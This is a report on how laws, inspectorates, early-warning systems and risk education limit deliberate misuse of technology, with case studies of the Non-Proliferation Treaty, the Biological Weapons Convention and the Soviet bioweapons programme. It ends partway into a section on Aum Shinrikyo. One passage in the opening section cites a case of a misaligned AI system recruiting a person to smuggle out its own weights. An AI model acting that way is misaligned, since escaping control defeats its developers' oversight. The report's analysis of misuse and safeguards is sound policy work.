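# Laws, inspectorates, early-warning systems and public education as safeguards against the misuse of technology

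## Misuse of technology and the four kinds of safeguard

Misuse of technology is the deliberate use of a technology to cause serious harm. Examples include a chemist turning pesticide ingredients into nerve agent, a gang locking a hospital's computers for ransom, and a government releasing a cultured germ over a city. Societies guard against such acts partly by building in locks, filters and tamper-resistant parts. They also rely on non-technical safeguards, which are rules, institutions and practices that limit misuse from outside the technology. This report focuses on four: laws, inspectorates (bodies that may enter a site and examine it), early-warning systems and education about risk. States have applied these safeguards to weapons, factories and fraud. Some legislators and scientists now want to extend them to synthetic biology (the design and construction of genetic material) and advanced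 artificial intelligence.

### Where misuse begins and ends

Misuse differs from other harm caused by technology because it is intentional. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define the misuse of AI as its intentional use for harmful ends, which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that "harmful" is a political word and keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, adds the condition that the user must act against the developer's intent. This condition suits a company worried about its customers, but it fits weapons badly, because a state that develops a nerve agent and then fires it is acting as the developer intended. Anderljung and Hazell's broader definition covers both misuse by customers and a state's harmful use of its own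 weapons.

If a thief steals a chlorine tanker to sell the truck and the tank leaks in a residential street, the poisoning is an accident in the course of a crime, because the thief did not mean to poison anyone. Opening the valve on purpose would be misuse. Biologists have separate words for accidents and misuse. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, follows the World Health Organization in using "biosafety" for inadvertent releases and exposures and "biosecurity" for intentional harm.

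Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is harder to place. Suppose a supplier doubts a customer's implausible story but sells them a dangerous chemical without asking questions. The customer commits the misuse, while the supplier, who wanted nobody hurt, is negligent, or perhaps reckless if the doubt was strong. Only a supplier who sells in order to help the attack takes part in the misuse. A commenter under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* puts negligent but unintended catastrophes between accident and misuse, and the careless supplier seems to belong there too.

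An AI system may also act against everyone's wishes, a failure that researchers call misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts cases by who bears the main responsibility and points out that in misuse the system may work exactly as designed. A product can therefore pass every reliability test and still be open to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A tool that faithfully serves its users also serves malicious ones. The Google DeepMind paper describes a borderline case in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The person's part in this is misuse, which the threat of prison may deter, while the system's part is misalignment and calls for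 other remedies.

Some dangers fit none of these categories. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, gives the example of AI upsetting nuclear deterrence, which could happen without a malicious user or a malfunction.

### The four safeguards

A law is a binding rule that a public authority makes and can enforce, or that states accept between themselves by treaty. It may be a prohibition, which forbids a weapon, product or use outright, or an access control, which limits who may obtain a material, tool or service, for example by requiring a licence. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the American think tank CNAS, groups such rules by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Nonproliferation agreements block access to the underlying technology. Bans forbid countries to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon, but do not restrict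 the underlying technology. Other treaties cap the quantity of a weapon or restrict only its use in war. CNAS also counts non-binding instruments and tacit restraint as arms control. Like company policies and professional codes, these are similar to law and can influence conduct, but no court punishes a breach.

Some laws require technical safeguards. If a statute orders AI companies to install a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs, the filter is a technical safeguard and the duty to install it is a non-technical one. This combination can fail if companies ignore the duty or if they install a filter that does not work.

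An inspectorate is a body with legal authority to enter, examine and report on sites or systems. Auditors do similar work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an audit as a formal review of compliance with standards, policies or procedures, by the organisation itself or by an independent third party. This definition does not include a right to enter against the owner's wishes, and an auditor who has that right by statute is effectively an inspector. Inspectors often start from a declaration, a statement by a state or company of what it holds and does, and compare it with what they find on the premises. Inspection is one part of verification, which covers every means of checking that a party keeps to a rule, including satellite photographs and intelligence.

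An early-warning system is a standing arrangement that must collect signs of danger, judge them and alert someone able to act. Unlike an inspection, which examines a known site, it is meant to detect undeclared events in places that may be on nobody's list, such as a tremor from a secret test, a cluster of odd pneumonias or a burst of fraudulent logins. Incident reporting, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as documenting and sharing cases of failure or misuse, supplies raw material, but the reports give no warning unless one person reads them and another can respond. Judging the signs also produces false alarms, which operators with a given set of instruments can usually reduce only by missing more real events.

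Risk education means teaching people about a danger so that they behave more safely or refuse to contribute to it. It may be aimed at possible victims, such as office staff who learn to recognise a fake invoice, or at possible contributors, such as students who learn what a stranger could do with their data. Under the guidance that *Unmet Expectations* describes, life scientists should have a "culture of responsibility", in which they follow rules without supervision and act on their own where no rule yet exists. A school drill that teaches people what a siren means is risk education, but the siren itself is a warning because it concerns an event already under way. Ordinary job training is different from risk education because it teaches people to do a job well, and they can also use those skills to cause harm.

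### From intent to harm

Before misuse can hurt anyone, a person must intend harm, know how to cause it, obtain materials and tools, and act. The action must then reach its victims. Anderljung and Hazell describe a similar "Misuse Chain", which runs from capabilities through misuse and harm to the response afterwards.

Law and education can both act on the first step, intent. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, institutions prevent deliberate harm by making it impossible or undesirable, and the threat of prison makes it undesirable. Education may persuade a technician to turn down the work. At the next step, knowledge, secrecy laws can keep a recipe from being published, and trained researchers may choose to leave out a detail. Access controls and inspectors who count stock safeguard materials. Once an attacker starts to act, a warning system may detect the purchases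 or test runs in time for the police to step in. Law also works at this point because courts punish failed attempts. As Anderljung and Hazell remark, an incompetent assassin still faces a charge of attempted murder. After an attack, warnings and prior education help people get out of the way.

Intervening at an early step has the advantage that nobody has been hurt yet. But most of the relevant technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses, so restricting knowledge or materials also restricts honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think later interventions are usually better targeted, because by then more is known about what the person is doing. They still favour early restrictions where the harm would be very large and later measures could not contain it, as with nuclear weapons.

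The best place for an early restriction is a chokepoint, a scarce material, tool or supplier that most ways of misusing a technology depend on. Companies that make DNA to order may be one, which is the reasoning behind synthesis screening (checking orders and customers before delivery). The standing objection is displacement, meaning that wrongdoers move to another supplier, method or place when one is closed. The Google DeepMind paper accepts that this applies to AI, since an adversary can switch to a less secure system if one developer adds protections and others do not.

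An attacker who must complete five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds overall about 3 times in 100. A safeguard that cuts the chance of completing one step to 10% lowers this to about 0.6 in 100, but the figure returns to 3 if the attacker finds an alternative as easy as the original step. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) also model computer attacks as requiring every step to succeed. They call this a first-order approximation because it ignores partial success, and for some steps they allow any one of several techniques to suffice.

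### Who the attackers are

States have money, laboratories and control of their own police. Domestic criminal law therefore does little to restrain a government's own weapons programme, and the main safeguards are treaties, foreign inspectors and other states' intelligence. Organised groups, such as criminal gangs and terrorist organisations, can divide the labour, but their messages and purchases leave traces that a warning system can detect. Lone individuals leave fewer traces and generally have fewer skills. Insiders, who have legitimate access to the technology, may work alone or for any of the others. A licence check does little to stop insiders, because they have already passed it, but stock counts and alert colleagues are more likely to catch them.

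For computer attacks, Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale that runs from amateur hobbyists to top-priority operations by the most capable states. Attackers at the bottom are far more numerous. *Who Should We Fear More* uses a simple mathematical model to examine whether weak actors' greater numbers make them the main danger in biological attacks. The model assumes that a few actors are very powerful, a great many are weak, and the chance of completing each step of an attack rises with power along an S-shaped curve. When an attack takes many steps, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, because weak actors tend to fail at one of them. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. The result depends on the assumed curves, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a technology that removes steps can change whom a society has to guard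 against.

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, almauroni quotes two specialists in the field, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that states and terrorist groups get too little scrutiny because of a fixation on the "lone wolf virus terrorist".

### Expected harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For misuse, a simple product expresses this:

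**expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies these three factors to attempts to make a dangerous pathogen, and makes the chance of success depend on how much time the attacker spends. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies similar quantities for each route of attack and adds the results. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, which gives four factors, one for each kind of safeguard.

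A hypothetical cleaning fluid that workshops need can also fill a building with poisonous gas. Every year ten people each try twice to use it as a weapon. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success injures 50 people, so the expected harm is 100 injuries a year. When technical colleges begin to teach what the gas does to people, two of the ten would-be attackers decide not to go ahead. A new law makes even a failed attempt a crime, and imprisoning some offenders after their first try lowers the average to 1.5 attempts each. Inspectors make workshops lock up their stock, so fewer attackers get enough fluid. Detectors linked to the fire brigade get people out of buildings sooner.

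| Safeguard in place | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Injuries per success | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 10% | 50 | 100 |
| Education | 8 | 2 | 10% | 50 | 80 |
| Law | 10 | 1.5 | 10% | 50 | 75 |
| Inspectorate | 10 | 2 | 6% | 50 | 60 |
| Early warning | 10 | 2 | 10% | 30 | 60 |
| All four | 8 | 1.5 | 6% | 30 | about 22 |

The injuries each safeguard would prevent alone add up to 125, more than there were to begin with. Because the factors multiply, each safeguard reduces only the harm that the others have left, so nobody can credit all four with their separate results.

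The table also assumes that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged, but real attackers may adapt. If the locked storerooms lead them to use a second fluid that works 9% of the time, the figure in the last row rises from about 22 to about 32. Deterrence can also reduce harm by less than the drop in attempts suggests. If a law prevents five of the original twenty attempts, but all five would have failed, attempts fall by a quarter while the two successes still happen and the expected harm stays at 100.

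Most of the numbers used to estimate real dangers are guesses. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the threat of epidemics started by lone attackers by multiplying six factors, from the number of people with relevant training to the deaths if an outbreak takes hold. His central estimate, assuming no further help from AI, is 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. He puts the chance of such an epidemic at about 0.15% a year. At that rate, a typical year has no deaths with or without a safeguard, so a decade without an epidemic is very weak evidence that the safeguard works.

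## How to judge whether a safeguard worked

A safeguard has worked if people suffered less harm with it than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), so researchers have to estimate it from other places, periods or people. For the most destructive weapons, they have very little evidence on which to base an estimate.

### Why success is hard to see

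A leader who considers building a nuclear bomb but drops the idea because they expect to be found out may leave no trace of it. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls such non-events "silent evidence", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb. Threats of sanctions are hard to judge for the same reason. Leaders anticipate sanctions when they decide whether to seek a bomb, according to a roundtable from the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF on a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. Sanctions therefore tend to fall on governments that the threat failed to deter, which makes them look less effective than they are.

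Old forecasts are an unreliable guide to what would have happened without a safeguard. In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy spoke of a possible world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Nine countries have them today. Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than Kennedy feared, but he may have been too pessimistic, and alliances, cost and superpower pressure could all have helped slow the spread.

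Rare disasters also leave researchers with few cases to study. Suppose countries were assigned to a treaty at random, and membership cut their chance of starting a weapons programme from 1% a year to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 4,700 country-years (one country observed for one year) in each group. With 190 countries split evenly, that would take about half a century. By contrast, if training cut the share of office workers who fall for a fake email from 20% to 10%, about 200 workers in each group would be enough.

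Better detection can make a problem look worse even as the problem shrinks. Imagine that ten members of a treaty cheat and inspectors catch two of them. Improved inspections then deter four of the ten and catch three of the remaining six. Cheating has fallen by 40%, but known violations have risen by half. Conversely, Iraq's record looked clean before 1991 because inspectors had missed its secret programme.

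Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty system did an important part of its job even in North Korea, which many people regard as its clearest failure, by exposing violations and so giving the United Nations and American diplomats grounds to act. Neither the treaty nor its inspectors had the power to punish anyone. It seems fair to judge inspectors by what they detect, but detection reduces harm only if somebody then acts effectively, and North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. Judging the system this way also risks making it nearly impossible to fault, because if both a clean record and an exposed violation count as success, the only failure left is a violation that nobody notices. Peh and Park accept that Iraq was such a failure. A count of violations is informative only alongside an estimate of how many the inspectors miss.

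### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the countries that joined it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes a bargain in which these five promise to work towards disarmament and to help the other parties obtain peaceful nuclear technology. In return, the others promise never to seek nuclear weapons, and a separate article requires them to accept international inspection. Argentina, which stayed out until 1995, called the bargain "the disarmament of the disarmed".

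India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn, in 2003. In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. In November members of Iran's parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

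No country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. Pessimists such as the political scientist Richard Betts argue that crediting the treaty for this reverses cause and effect, because countries join when they have little or no intention of building a bomb. This is a selection effect, in which a comparison misleads because those who accepted a safeguard already differed from those who did not.

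A selection effect can be large even if a treaty does nothing. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want a bomb and will all try to build one, whatever they sign. Four of these ten join the treaty for appearances, along with 76 of the 90 uninterested countries. Then 5% of the 80 members start a weapons programme, compared with 30% of the 20 outsiders, so membership seems to cut the risk to a sixth.

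The ideal experiment would compare the real world with an identical one in which the treaty never existed. The next best would compare countries assigned to membership at random, but *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, also from CSIS, explains that this is impossible too because governments choose whether to join. Some never wanted a bomb. Others did, but signed under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and were then held back by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In a third group, new leaders with nuclear ambitions inherit the treaty from their predecessors and cannot leave it without revealing their plans. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but members of all three have reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb. CSIS therefore suggests that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", economists'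 term for a question that no analysis of the available data can settle.

Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has reduced proliferation. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tallied 13 earlier studies and found that six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies draw on much the same short history, so together they are a weaker test than 13 separate experiments would be. Weapons programmes are secret, so researchers also disagree about when some of them began and ended, and recoding a few events can change a study's conclusion.

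In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for selection. As CSIS describes their method, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then used this and other characteristics to match country-years that were very similar except that only one country was a member. They then ran a regression on the matched sample to estimate how membership relates to the pursuit of nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of pursuing them was 6.65% a year for non-members and 1.14% for members.

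If these chances stay constant and each year is independent of the last, the probability of at least one year of pursuit in a decade is:

**outside: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50%**

**inside: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11%**

These figures cover the pursuit of weapons, which often ends without a bomb. The constant rate is also unrealistic, because a few determined countries account for much of the risk. If half the outsiders had a 13.3% chance of pursuing weapons each year and the rest had none, the average would still be 6.65%, but only about 38% of outsiders would pursue them within ten years.

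The main objection to the study is that it may not account for hidden motives. Two governments may look alike in trade, wealth and military rivalries while one secretly wants a bomb, and matching cannot correct for a difference that nobody has measured. If governments that secretly want a bomb are also more likely to stay out of the treaty, part of the gap between 6.65% and 1.14% reflects their ambition rather than the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their model measures preferences imperfectly, but their sensitivity analysis indicates that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to overturn the result.

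This reply makes it less likely that the treaty had no effect or a harmful one. It is less reassuring about the size of the benefit, since a moderate hidden influence could shrink the gap considerably without reversing it. Measurement error could also go either way. A member that pursues weapons has more reason than an outsider to hide the work, because it is breaking its word, but it also has inspectors looking for it. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, which seems right. Jeffrey Kaplow, in a later book that combines declassified documents with new data on membership and weapons pursuit, also regards the wider system of nonproliferation agreements as a success.

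### Treaties in general

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), a much broader review, reached a bleaker conclusion. The team searched 11 databases for every quantitative study of what treaties achieve and screened 24,096 records, says lead author Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer, in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools separate studies statistically, co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

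Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion, were the only adjustable design feature that showed promise. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

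The word "failed" in the review's title is stronger than these results support. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that many treaties either have not worked or lack rigorous study. A finding of no significant effect could mean either, and the review's method makes the two harder to tell apart. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). A treaty with a large effect but little data can therefore have the same Z-statistic as one with a small effect and plenty of data.

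Pooling studies does not remove their selection effects either. The review's worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and expect few consequences if they break them. If so, the convention may look more harmful than it is because it attracts some of the worst offenders. The NPT attracts countries with no interest in a bomb, which may make it seem more useful than it is.

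The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, since governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already mean to keep. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, which suggests that a member's interest in complying can matter more than the threat of punishment. Penalties are also unreliable. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure* (2025), which pools 37 studies of economic sanctions, notes that almost four decades of research have produced no consensus on what makes sanctions succeed.

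Peh and Park's argument also makes the poor result for oversight and transparency harder to interpret. The UN Security Council cannot punish a violation it does not know about. Oversight might therefore have little effect alone but a large effect when combined with penalties, and a comparison that takes one feature at a time could miss this. Even classifying a treaty by its features is hard. The NPT's text contains no enforcement mechanism, but CSIS points out that other states have enforced it with sanctions and military force.

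The review is a poor guide to treaties on catastrophic weapons. Neither Poirier and Hoffman's summary nor the two popular accounts give the number of security treaties among the 53. If the 53 were divided evenly among the six fields, about nine would concern security, and only some of those would deal with weapons capable of mass killing. When the project began, its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of the fields to compare, but not security. An average over such a mixture is a reason to distrust claims that any new treaty will help. Fuhrmann and Lupu's study deserves more weight on the NPT, because they examined that treaty and tried to correct for which countries chose to join.

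### Ranking the evidence

Research designs differ mainly in how well they deal with selection.

| Design | Where the comparison comes from | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the safeguard | Small samples, dropouts, artificial conditions |
| Natural experiment | An outside event or arbitrary rule decides, almost as chance would | The rule may not be as arbitrary as it looks |
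| Matched comparison | Researchers pair similar cases with and without the safeguard | Differences that nobody measured |
| Case history | Researchers reconstruct one sequence of decisions | Secret motives, missing records, choice of a convenient case |

A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence of whether a safeguard worked because, with enough participants, random assignment balances the groups even on motives that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers have run such trials on company inspections and staff training. A natural experiment can be nearly as good. For example, if a licensing law applies only to firms with more than 50 workers, a researcher can compare firms just above and just below that threshold. The comparison loses its value if owners stay at 50 workers to avoid the law.

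Of the four designs, case histories provide the weakest evidence of a general effect, but they can show how a safeguard worked. A cabinet minute recording that ministers abandoned a weapons plan because they feared inspectors would be better evidence about that decision than any regression. Generalising from such a case is risky, particularly if the historian chose it because its outcome was already famous. Raw before-and-after counts and simple comparisons of treaty members with non-members, such as the observation that few NPT members have nuclear weapons, rank below all four designs.

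The ranking holds only if each study is well conducted. A trial in which half the participants drop out may provide weaker evidence than a careful matched comparison. Relevance also matters, because the best designs suit harms that are frequent and fairly small. An experimenter can send fake emails to thousands of employees, but nobody can randomly assign countries to a nuclear treaty. An excellent trial of email training therefore provides little evidence about whether education would stop a scientist from joining a weapons programme.

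When a disaster is too rare to count, researchers can test one of the steps that lead to it. They can hide a known quantity of material and see whether inspectors find it, or have a tester pose as a suspicious customer and see whether the supplier refuses. These tests can be randomised and repeated. They measure how often the safeguard blocks that step, but not how often people who are blocked switch to another method or supplier.

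## Treaties and criminal laws that forbid a weapon or a use

A prohibition can limit misuse in three ways. Courts or other states may punish people who break it. People may come to share the norm behind it and refuse to break it even when they could get away with it. The prohibition also gives others a legal ground to act, so police can ask a judge for a search warrant, or one government can demand an explanation from another. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 depends mostly on norms and legal grounds, because it has no inspectorate and almost no means of punishment.

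### Deterrence and taboo

In the standard economic account of crime, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a violation pays when:

**benefit > chance of punishment × penalty**

A dealer who can earn $10,000 by selling a banned chemical and faces a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine will sell, because the expected penalty is only $5,000. Raising the chance of punishment above 10% or the fine above $200,000 would make the expected penalty larger than the earnings, and in the formula the two changes are equivalent.

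Offenders seem to respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. In Minneapolis, the criminologists Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly assigned half of 110 high-crime spots to receive about twice as much police patrol, which reduced crime calls by 6% to 13%. In Florida, the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary studied offenders as they turned 18 and became subject to much harsher adult sentences. Offending fell by only about 2%, and the estimate ruled out a fall of 11% or more. Both results concern ordinary crime, much of it impulsive. Someone who spends two years building a weapon presumably plans further ahead, so long sentences might deter them more, but there are too few cases to check.

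The chance that a state is punished for violating a treaty is the chance that others discover the violation times the chance that they then respond in a way that hurts the state. If those chances are 50% and 10%, the chance of punishment is 5%, and perfect detection would raise it only to 10%. This calculation omits a further advantage of early discovery, which is that a violator whom the police stop before the weapon works loses the benefit of the weapon as well as being punished.

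Political scientists call a norm a taboo when it is so strong that leaders rule out using a weapon without weighing its advantages. Nina Tannenwald has argued that a taboo helps explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The public may hold it less firmly. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, roughly 60% of American respondents approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians and spare 20,000 American soldiers. Survey answers are poor evidence of what a president would do, but they are a reason not to treat decades of non-use as proof of a taboo.

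### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

In 1968 Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and admit international inspectors. Britain had ended its own offensive programme in 1956 because it saw no military use for biological weapons alongside nuclear ones, according to Asia Times' *Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021). In 1969 the United States renounced its biological weapons and decided to destroy its stockpile whether or not a treaty followed, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

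The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971. Soviet and American negotiators then dropped a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification from the British draft, writes Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Moscow would not consider foreign inspectors on its territory until the second half of the 1980s, so it would not have joined a treaty that required them in 1971.

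The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in 1975 and now has 189 members, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of a type or in a quantity that can't be justified by a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines. They also give up equipment designed to deliver these agents as weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

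Because this ban depends on purpose, it covers even germs that nobody has discovered yet, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains. Relying on purpose also makes cheating hard to prove, since a vat of anthrax may be meant for a vaccine or for a bomb. For this reason, Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, reject Russian proposals to check compliance by counting materials.

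A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, which once included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can also investigate, but only when someone alleges that a weapon has been used. The Council endorsed the procedure for these investigations in 1988, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018).

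### The secret Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. By Leitenberg's account, the programme grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons, were ready to start producing agents if war with the United States seemed likely. The Soviet delivery systems could reach Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States.

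In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk after someone removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody replaced it. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths and blamed contaminated meat, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. From 1984 the American government accused the Soviet Union every year of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996), the Soviet ambassador told a 1986 review conference that his country had no biological weapons, and in 1987 the Soviet Union declared five military laboratories. Other governments could not settle the matter because they had no right to visit Soviet facilities.

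Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Soviet programme's main research institutes, settled the question when he defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a network of further laboratories under civilian cover. The Guardian's obituary (2001) reported that for a long time he had not known that his work violated the treaty, and that the programme increasingly distressed him. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied it.

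Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, under American pressure. Congress had barred aid for dismantling Russian strategic weapons unless the president certified that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements. That September Russia promised to open its military sites to American and British visitors. Western aid programmes gained access to civilian facilities and helped convert them to legitimate work. But the talks on the military sites collapsed in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. According to The Washington Times (2025), an American government report says that Russia's offensive programme "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. Russia denies having such a programme, and outsiders cannot verify the denial.

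Without inspectors, the Soviet Union also could not check on the United States. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, American agencies used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence a false story that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's summary of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, suggests that the story may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

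### The verification protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, BWC members negotiated a protocol to add the verification that the treaty lacked. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* describes its three elements: compulsory declarations of dual-use facilities, routine visits to them, and short-notice investigations of suspect sites or outbreaks. The protocol's designers hoped to make cheating more complicated and less certain to stay hidden. They did not expect to catch violators as reliably as nuclear or chemical inspectors do, because a modern drug plant can flush its pipes and remove every trace of an agent within hours.

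On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes could save it. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) records his reasons. He said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. States would declare an almost random selection of their facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat. For a hypothetical example, if a country has 5,000 relevant sites, declares 500 and receives 50 visits a year, an average site has a 1% chance of a visit each year, and a secret weapons plant has none if its owners leave it off the list. Mahley added that visits would put trade secrets and biodefence work at risk.

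His argument is strong against routine visits but weaker against short-notice investigations, where the accuser chooses the site and may have a good source. After Pasechnik defected, Western governments had a fair idea of where to look but no right to enter. A host could still delay inspectors while it cleaned the pipes, so an investigation might find nothing, though refusing or delaying entry would itself look suspicious.

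More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had just supported the draft as a basis for agreement. The chairman decided it made no sense to continue without the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. The talks might have failed anyway, because some countries were demanding an end to export controls among members, which the United States and its allies would not accept.

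### The working group of 2026

Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when Russia took accusations against the United States and Ukraine to the Security Council, which rejected them. A review conference that year set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus and was given until the next review conference, due in 2027. Littlewood and Lentzos found that China, Iran and Russia wanted a single, legally binding agreement, while the United States, Britain and the European Union preferred to build on existing measures gradually. A mix of other states was willing to consider either approach.

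Delegates at the February 2026 session clearly agreed that the 2027 conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, but they still argued over whether its task should include "possible legally-binding measures". By the end of the August session they had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because states may abandon any agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. In one of the hardest disputes, some states wanted easier access to biological materials and technology while others insisted on their right to refuse transfers, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks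 imploding" without agreement.

The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with five days to finish the report. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, pointed out in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance. Members were to set the date of the 2027 conference at a meeting on 14–16 December. Even complete success would produce only a scientific advisory body, a scheme for international cooperation and more talks on verification, but no inspectorate.

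Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) continue to accuse each other of violating it. In May 2026, Russia's ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* cites the case as a sign that the convention is becoming a forum for political accusations. Inspectors could also help by clearing states that are falsely accused.

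### Aum Shinrikyo and Japanese law

The BWC also requires each member to ban biological weapons on its own territory. Japan did so in 1982, but it had no equivalent law against making or possessing the nerve agent sarin when the religious movement Aum Shinrikyo began working on biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s.

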